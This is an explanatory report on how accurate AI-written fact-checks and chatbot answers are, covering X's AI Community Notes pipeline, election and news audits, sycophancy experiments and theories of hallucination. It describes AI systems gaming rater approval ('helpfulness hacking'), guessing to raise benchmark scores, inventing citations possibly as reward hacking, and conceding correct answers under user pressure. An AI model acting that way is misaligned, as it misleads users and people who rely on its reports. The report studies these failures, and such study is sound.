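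Under those rules, raters see a new AI writer's work only if at least 95% of its latest 50 notes have links that open. This would exclude a model that writes addresses from memory, as GPT-5.5 did when 30% of its links were dead. The Community Writer has a stricter check for posts with pictures or video, in which a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says a picture is from another event, the source must contain that exact picture. Miller and colleagues describe no equivalent check dedicated to the sources for text-only posts.

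The Community Writer also checks relevance with ClaimOpinion, a small language model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. Two versions of Grok draft up to three notes each, and the Community Writer uses ClaimOpinion to choose the best from each version. X trained ClaimOpinion on past tags and rating outcomes, so its standard for addressing the claim is whatever raters have rewarded. It also can't look anything up, so it can't recognise a false statement that sounds plausible.

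Additional models filter out most of the drafts, rejecting those that raters are unlikely to approve, including drafts that resemble recent failures. Of 682,889 posts in the largest feed that X supplies to AI writers, the system drafted notes on 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981, and X showed notes on 946.

After submission, a deletion model checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time and helps to explain why the system uses so few ratings. But a few hostile early raters can also get an accurate note withdrawn, and a correction of the rumour about Pratt's votes would be an obvious candidate.

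### What a writer tuned to ratings is optimised for

X optimises the Community Writer for agreement among raters at almost every stage, so accuracy counts only to the extent that raters notice and reward it. X further trained one of the system's two Grok models on what people had previously found helpful, and the models that select posts, reject drafts and delete notes all predict whether raters will agree that a note is helpful.

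X's limits on output strengthen the incentive. An AI writer's hit rate is the number of its notes that X shows minus the number that raters reject as not helpful, all divided by its total number of notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. An operator can raise the rate by writing more accurate notes or by avoiding subjects on which raters rarely agree, even if false claims about them are common. Miller and colleagues' system already skips posts that seem unlikely to get a visible note. This is a sensible use of volunteers' time, but it could leave the most contentious falsehoods to human writers.

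Li, De and colleagues, who include three of the Community Writer's developers, warned in 2025 about "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive but inaccurate notes that raters approve. In the same paper, they proposed training models on predicted ratings. Helpfulness hacking could happen if raters sometimes miss errors, even if persuasive text is no less accurate in general. Miller and colleagues report no test of whether the Community Writer's notes are true. As evidence that Community Notes are accurate, they cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID vaccines, published before X allowed AI writers.

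Human feedback can still correct facts as well as tone. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes "collaborative notes", which a model rewrites using raters' suggestions if the raters find the first version unhelpful. A rater who knows that a photograph shows a different town can get the error fixed. But the process stops when the note has a stable helpful rating or after two weeks, so agreement among raters again determines when a note is good enough.

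*Better with Experience* (2026) evaluates health notes by checking that the evidence is relevant and correctly represented before assessing helpfulness. This order is safer because a pleasant tone can't make up for a misquoted source.

### The missing audit

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for AI-written notes on X. The closest thing to an audit is CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), which found numerous AI notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context, but did not calculate what share of all AI notes these were. One bot wrote that an incident on 9 September 2025 happened after Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and another called Trump a "private citizen". Both errors seem to come from the same kind of outdated knowledge that made ChatGPT deny Maduro's capture. Raters kept these notes from appearing.

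A false AI-written note can spread even if raters reject it. In October 2025, the bot Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that the video was current. X never showed the note to the public, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The bot eventually corrected itself.

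Developers of smaller AI writers give practical reasons why their bots make errors or write nothing. DiResta's bot often can't read official election websites because they block automated visitors, so it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information. DiResta still approves each note by hand. *World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, describes a bot that opens the cited page and uses a model to check whether the text supports the note, a comparison missing from Li and Bakker's final checks. The bot also gained stronger filters after producing too many poor notes. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, by Mahadevan, describes a test bot that declines if the fact-check it finds covers a related topic but not the post's claim. That rule would have kept it from citing AAP FactCheck's article on older homeless women in reply to Ananda-Rajah.

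Such precautions should help, but without an audit no one can tell how many false notes reach the public. In the four weeks of June 2026 that Miller and colleagues studied, X showed notes by the Community Writer on about 3,600 posts. Medical experts found that 97.5% of earlier notes on vaccines were accurate. At that rate, about 90 of the posts would have carried an inaccurate correction, or about 360 if only 90% of the notes were accurate.

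## How often do chatbots fail independent checks on news and public information?

Journalists, fact-checkers and researchers have done much more thorough audits of the chatbots that people question directly than of the AI writers on X. The failure rates they published in 2025 and 2026 range from 1% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they asked and what they counted as a failure, so each rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

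### What counts as a failure

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed only because of bias or choice of sources.

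Other auditors count non-answers as failures. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots on false claims that were then spreading online and reported a "fail rate" of 40%. Of the 330 answers, 28.5% contained false information and 11.5% were non-answers. By August the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, and NewsGuard found that 35% of their answers were false. The fail rate had fallen by five points, while the share of false answers had risen by more than six. NewsGuard tested different claims in the two audits, so this may not be a real trend. But because the fail rate can improve while chatbots give more false answers, it is a poor guide for anyone who wants accurate corrections.

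The best-known figure, 45%, comes from an October 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries each asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, including "Who is the pope?" and "Can Trump run for a third term?" Journalists graded more than 2,700 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and whether the answer kept opinion separate from fact.

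The AI assistants gave answers with a significant problem on at least one of the five criteria 45% of the time. Sourcing was the most common problem and was seriously deficient in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025) overstates the result by reporting that AI assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time.

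One product, Gemini, also raised the average. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing, according to *Fake (AI) News*, a blog post that quotes the study. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The EBU and BBC acknowledged progress since an earlier BBC study but concluded that assistants were still not a reliable way to get news. The companies have since replaced most of the models involved, so the figures are better evidence about chatbots in 2025 than about current ones.

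### Old rules, local rules and changing answers

Most auditors ask each question once, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from this benchmark. Some of the 22 were simple factual queries, while others concerned contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) reports that Full Fact tested five models.

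The graders used five criteria. Factuality covers accuracy and fair representation of the evidence, and transparency covers sources and admissions of uncertainty. Timeliness means that the answer is current, and consistency means that it stays materially the same over time and when the question is reworded. Civic responsibility means that the answer is balanced and doesn't amplify misinformation.

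Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were less obvious ones. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure, and several gave one UK nation's rules as if they applied in all four. For example, England's prescription charges do not apply in Wales, where prescriptions are free.

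A reader has little chance of noticing this second fault. The sentence may be accurate and may cite an official page that supports it word for word, but it doesn't say that the information applies only to England. A reader in Cardiff who doesn't already know that the rules differ has no reason to look for that restriction.

Inconsistency was rarer. Full Fact found a handful of clear cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. A chatbot that answers correctly one day can evidently reach the right information, so a lack of available information can't fully explain its wrong answer on another day. ChatGPT's two answers about Maduro's capture were also inconsistent, and the difference was whether it had searched the web.

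### Fake pictures and false captions

Full Fact (2026) separately asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that its journalists were writing about, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. These errors show what kinds of mistakes chatbots make on the posts that most need correcting. They don't show how often chatbots err on ordinary questions, because 39 is a count rather than a rate and the claims had already misled people.

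Most of the errors concerned images. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini mistook an AI-generated picture of the Earth for a photograph from Artemis II, the crewed mission around the Moon. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as showing Tel Aviv, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly described it as old. Grok appears on the list most often.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake. It said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, when only the caption was false. The answer fails as a correction because its explanation is false, and anyone who can show that the fire happened will have grounds to dismiss it. A grader who recorded only verdicts might well pass it anyway, since it tells the reader to distrust the post.

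Full Fact repeated the questions after publishing its own fact-checks online. It listed far fewer errors from these later tests, but some models repeated their earlier mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still treated the Artemis II image as real. Grok also made a new error, denying that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York months after he had taken office.

### Questions about how to vote

The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several audits of chatbots. The most fully documented is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism. In June 2026, ISD asked six models that could search the web 20 questions about each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers.

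Fifteen of the 20 questions were ones a voter might ask, such as "Can someone else return my ballot for me in Arizona?" The researchers wrote full reference answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible faults in each response, and seven analysts assigned the grades. An answer was "incomplete" if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could run into trouble, for instance by missing a deadline. It was "outdated" if it presented old dates or superseded law as current, and "inaccurate" if it contradicted the reference in any other way.

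In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The figure to compare with error rates elsewhere is the 12% that were outdated or inaccurate. The 29% that were not both accurate and complete is a broader measure because it includes incomplete answers, some of which, de la Fuente and colleagues say, lacked only details that would arguably have been useful.

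The other five questions for each state were loaded, built around common suspicions about fraud. The table shows how the models did on both kinds of question. The Spanish figures for Grok and Claude are calculated from the published drops.

| Model | Voter questions: accurate and complete, English | Voter questions: accurate and complete, Spanish | Loaded questions: no clear position, English |
|---|---|---|---|
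| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | at most 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% | at most 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% | at most 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | at most 4% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 22% |

GPT-5.5 did best here, though it guesses freely on AA-Omniscience, where it can't search. The lower four chatbots' results in English are too close to rank, because the researchers asked each question only once and had to question Meta's chatbot by hand but used APIs for the others.

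In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete. Omissions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the drop from English, even though Spanish answers were about as long as English ones. Outdated and inaccurate answers also rose, to 18%.

Nearly all the models gave some of the same outdated answers. If an Arizona voter's signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file, the voter has five calendar days after the election to fix it. Every model except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days. For an election on Tuesday 3 November, that put the deadline on Tuesday the 10th instead of Sunday the 8th. In Pennsylvania, every model stated in at least one language that officials could reject a ballot solely because its envelope had a missing or wrong date, although a court had ruled against this in 2025.

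Four such questions, out of 150, accounted for about a tenth of the outdated or inaccurate answers. When many web pages state the old rule and few state the new one, another chatbot will probably find the same pages, so asking it is a weak check.

Whether chatbots included a caveat depended on how the researchers worded the question. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, the chatbots mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the alternative. The models could evidently find the exception, but they often left it out when the user didn't know to ask, which is when a voter most needs it.

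De la Fuente and colleagues chose these ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the national error rate was probably lower.

### The October study and the companies' replies

A second study, of a different set of chatbots, produced a similar headline figure. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG): ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results as reported by NPR, the American public radio network. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. They considered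 the other faulty answers, more than half of those with errors, unlikely to do practical harm.

The chatbots gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions 13.9% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely. It was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

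Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, the interface developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that its own comparison had found that Claude's API and web answers were similar. The objection is reasonable in principle, and it also applies to five of the six models in ISD's audit, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had shown that its consumer app gave the right deadlines. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions, which may be true but doesn't contradict the result.

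In a third test, *The Washington Post* examined 3,000 voter guides that chatbots had written. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and that 22% of the districts they did name were wrong. The article calls the first figure a "nearly 48-percent error rate", although it counts missing districts rather than wrong ones. On those figures, about 41% of guides had the right district, 11% had a wrong one and 48% had none. A guide without a district isn't much use, but a guide with the wrong one can lead voters to research the wrong candidates.

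Other mistakes in the guides were made up, such as a race for a Missouri Senate seat that was not up for election. Wilkins also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of American voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information, so probably few people saw such errors.

### Loaded questions and foreign propaganda

Chatbots did much better when the question already contained the falsehood. On ISD's loaded questions, they refuted the suspicion in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in only 1% and 2%. A language model graded the answers, and a manual check of a 5% sample found it 92% to 100% accurate. At 92% accuracy, the grading can't distinguish an affirmation rate of 1% from one of 3%, but such errors are too few to overturn the overall result.

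However, a clear refutation was not always the right answer. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about ballot harvesting (collecting and returning other people's ballots) in North Carolina. ISD asked two questions on this topic. One was based on illegal harvesting in the state's 9th congressional district in 2018, which did happen and led officials to throw out the result. The other asked how many more elections harvesting could have influenced without anyone knowing, which nobody can answer. Some of the hedging by Gemini and Muse Spark may therefore have been accurate, and a chatbot that denied every suspicion could score higher than one that weighed each of them.

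NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports similarly favourable results on newer claims. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, they put these 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

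NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. It called answers that met only one or two of these conditions "muddled" and counted them as failures too. By this fairly strict standard, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the claim about the monastery.

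Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but a fake video had used its name. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. A check that scored each claim separately would have given it credit for that caveat, though many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

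NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary web search, counting only complete failures, meaning answers that never challenged the false story or first pages of search results on which every relevant link repeated it uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links did, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The first objection has some merit for muddled answers, but little for summaries that never question a false story.

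NPR checked the gist and central facts of each answer, not every sentence, so the three-quarters figure measures correct verdicts, and a debunk could still contain false details. NPR's article also cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

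What people learn from chatbots is a more direct measure of benefit. In an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, participants researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost exactly as much with the chatbot as with the search engine. This result is compatible with errors in individual answers, since a source that is sometimes wrong can still leave people better informed.

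### Giving way to the user

Nearly all these audits graded the first reply to a single question. De la Fuente and colleagues call their own results a best case because real users argue back.

When NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York, all five declined at first. After two or three more messages, including one in which the supposed voter was "in a hurry", all except Gemini listed candidates for the liberal and conservative voters that NPR had invented. This is a mild form of the problem, because the chatbots abandoned a policy rather than a fact. OpenAI complained that the test was designed to get a particular response and did not represent normal use. That is a fair objection to using the test to measure how often chatbots fail, but a rule that chatbots drop when a user claims to be in a hurry is still weak.

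UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, and University College London (UCL) also tested whether chatbots would abandon facts. They presented their report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Its several experiments together covered up to 33 models and 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions about climate science correctly, according to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026).

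Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers obtained factual answers from 15 models and then repeatedly disagreed with them. It reports that all 15 eventually adopted the user's false position. This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. The result doesn't conflict with the 90% figure, which describes how models answer when asked, before anyone argues with them.

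All 15 models eventually gave way, but this doesn't show how many correct answers a typical user could overturn, or how quickly. Even a model that gives way to only 5% of challenges would have a 92% chance of giving way at least once over ten conversations with five challenges each, if the challenges were independent.

It is still a serious weakness in a program that people use to settle arguments. People who believe a false claim are the most likely to keep disputing a correction, and if the chatbot eventually concedes, they can share its answer as an apparent endorsement.

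Training models to hold their position would not be enough to fix this, because users are sometimes right. In the climate experiment the user was always wrong, so a model that ignored every objection would have got a perfect score. But anyone who told ChatGPT on 3 January that Maduro had been captured was correcting a real error, and a model that never gave way would have kept denying the capture.

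## Why do models assert what they do not know?

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. The correct answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them said it didn't know.

The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper that gives probably the best-known explanation of such answers. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI. The paper argues that pretraining makes some false statements almost certain, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

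### From writing text to judging it

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every text it could write, so it can serve as a classifier that accepts likely statements and rejects unlikely ones. Kalai and colleagues use this to relate how often a model writes something false to how well it can distinguish valid statements from errors.

They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The model accepts an item if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

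$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

- err is the probability that the model writes an error when it generates text.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements among all plausible ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the data.

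In the proof, each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Each valid statement that it wrongly rejects appears in the test at half its frequency in the data. If the model is calibrated, it gives the rejected statements the same total probability as they have in the data. The valid ones among them can get a total of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

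Suppose the training data never mentions a certain person's birthday. One date is true and the other 364 are false, and the model can do no better than give each a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

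Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training data, so a model can learn to tell good spelling from bad. Its err_iiv is therefore low, and it rarely misspells anything. But it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name, so pretraining can produce a model with faultless English and unreliable facts, even if every sentence in its training data is true.

### Facts seen once

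Kalai and colleagues extend a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) to estimate how many facts a model is missing. The error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that remembers every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses only about the others. Its error rate is still about 20%, so these errors don't come from forgetting facts seen only once. Those facts matter because they indicate how much the data leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a large sample are about people it mentions only once, then about a fifth of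 further statements of the same kind will be about people it doesn't mention at all.

"At least 20%" is also a rounded figure. With 99% probability, the full bound is

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c* (364 for a birthday) and *N* is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model and sr = 20%, this gives 19% with a billion examples but only 8% with a million.

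The 20% rate applies when topics come up in users' questions as often as they do in the training data. Someone who asks about Einstein will see hardly any errors, while someone who asks about private individuals will see far more than 20%. A fact-checker who asks about this morning's rumour will see a rate closer to the one for private individuals.

In simulations, Miao and Kearns varied the novelty of the training set and found that hallucination changed as the theory predicted, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). Their paper, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), adds that the exact numbers varied widely with the type of model and the data, so nobody can calculate a real model's error rate by counting rare facts. Miao and Kearns also reduced false statements by deliberately making a model miscalibrated, so that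 it favoured the facts it had learned well. This is consistent with the bound, which falls as δ increases.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training teaches models, to some extent, to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't go further because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

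Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that the researchers reviewed use this kind of right-or-wrong scoring. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. "I don't know" would probably count as a reply that doesn't help.

Kalai and colleagues showed the effect on rankings by running two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to guess when unsure.

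| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini was wrong nearly four times as often. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. It had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, and accuracy scoring had penalised it for that.

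The remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points and an abstention scores 0, a model with confidence *p* expects

$$p-(1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. At a confidence of 0.6, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 0.8 it is worth 0.2 points, so the model should answer. (The 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

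The AA-Omniscience index deducts one point per error, which makes answering worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident. That threshold seems too low for public corrections. If a bot used it, almost half of the posts it called false could be true.

The incentive to guess is only part of the explanation. Google and OpenAI compete on the same leaderboards, yet in autumn 2026 the hallucination rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers evidently have a good deal of freedom to decide how often their models guess.

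### Telling the model what an error costs

Earlier tests that penalized errors usually didn't tell the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. For example, a question might state that abstaining earns 75% credit, which creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. A good model should then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

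The researchers tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. In each cell of the table, the first score is without the safeguard and the second is with it. A score of 1 means every answer was right.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
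|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer who wants to top a leaderboard has a reason to leave it out. It helps in every case when the rule is stated, but it also helps when the penalty for errors is unstated, so penalising errors is enough to reward caution. The gains in the "no penalty, rule stated" column come from a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

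Without the safeguard, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Models also guessed less when the stated penalty for errors was higher, but they still guessed far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to answer nothing.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Someone who wants to know if a post is true won't add that they will deduct three points for a mistake. The developer of a fact-checking bot could put such a rule in the bot's instructions, though these results suggest that it would still be overconfident.

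### Misconceptions and reasoning errors

The bound assumes that everything in the training data is true. Kalai and colleagues reasonably say that errors in the data should only raise a model's error rate, but their theory doesn't predict which errors the model will learn. Unlike a birthday that appears once, a popular misconception appears many times in the training data. The preprint describes such cases as "garbage in, garbage out", doesn't treat them formally, and notes that post-training has reduced some of them.

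A penalty for errors won't make a model abstain if it is confident and wrong. This is a serious problem for corrections, which usually address a claim that many people are repeating. Outdated rules, such as Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature, cause the same problem, because a model that has read one on many pages may be quite confident about it.

Reasoning errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten separate attempts how many times D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The right answer is 1. The model processes text as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues class this kind of error as the result of a poor model for the task, and the bound covers it because such a model also can't identify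 a valid count. But better reasoning fixed the error in practice, and that has little to do with rare facts or exam scoring.

But reasoning doesn't always help. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) cites several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than comparable models without reasoning, even though they did better on the tasks. It also cites work that found increased hallucination, or a "hallucination tax", from reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful answers.

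The theory does not cover relevance. It treats an error as something a grader can recognise from the question and the answer alone. The preprint sets aside cases such as a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. MUSE's reply about the EU's constitution, which rebutted something the law teacher had never claimed, is a similar misreading, and neither rare facts nor a reward for guessing explains it.

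### Long explanations

Most of the argument concerns questions with one short answer. Kalai and colleagues extend it to longer texts by counting a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, but they accept that counting the falsehoods would be more natural. A model writing an explanation can also leave out a doubtful detail and keep the rest, whereas with a short-answer question it can only answer or abstain.

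Scoring can discourage that too. F1@K, the measure that Wei and colleagues devised for long answers, does count errors, but it also rewards length. For an answer with no more than K supported claims, it simplifies to

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{K+S+N}$$

where *S* and *N* are again the numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the probability that the claim is supported is more than half the current score. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.6 at K = 40, so it would pay to add a claim with a 31% chance of being true. This test was designed to measure factual accuracy, and it rewards statements that are probably false.

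Scoring answers against a checklist can encourage guessing more than short-answer tests do. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted clinically significant errors into medical answers, then scored both versions with the rubrics of three benchmarks. The most common result was a tie, and in some cases the version with the error scored higher. If an extra statement can earn a point when it is right and usually loses none when it is wrong, the incentive to guess is at least as strong in explanations as in short answers. This is an inference from how the tests work, since nobody has shown how much such scoring contributes to the errors in AI-written corrections.

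Leaving out every doubtful detail also has a drawback, because the detail a model is least sure of may be the one the reader asked about.

### Invented references

The argument about rare facts doesn't explain invented references very well. A published paper usually appears in many places, such as reference lists, CVs and publishers' websites, so few papers should appear only once in the training data. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but they don't test it.

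*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether post-training encourages models to invent references. The study used 900 questions about American court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known works, a third real but obscure ones, and a third works that don't exist. Naboulsi put the questions to twelve versions of open models, saved at successive stages of training, to compare each post-trained model with the pretrained model it came from.

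On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented or misused citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% at the end of post-training. Asking for at least two citations raised the rate in post-trained models from 34% to 74%, averaged over all the questions, but lowered it in pretrained models from 9% to under 1%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect on the post-trained models, so length doesn't explain the increase.

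These results are consistent with the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but they don't establish it. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise the rate most for obscure works, where bluffing is most likely, but it didn't. Pretrained models also gave a citation in only 5–21% of their answers, compared with 76–84% for the fully trained models, and an answer without citations can't contain a false one. A model that has learned to follow instructions may supply two references simply because the user asked for two. Naboulsi notes that only an experiment that changed the reward during training could settle whether the reward is the cause.

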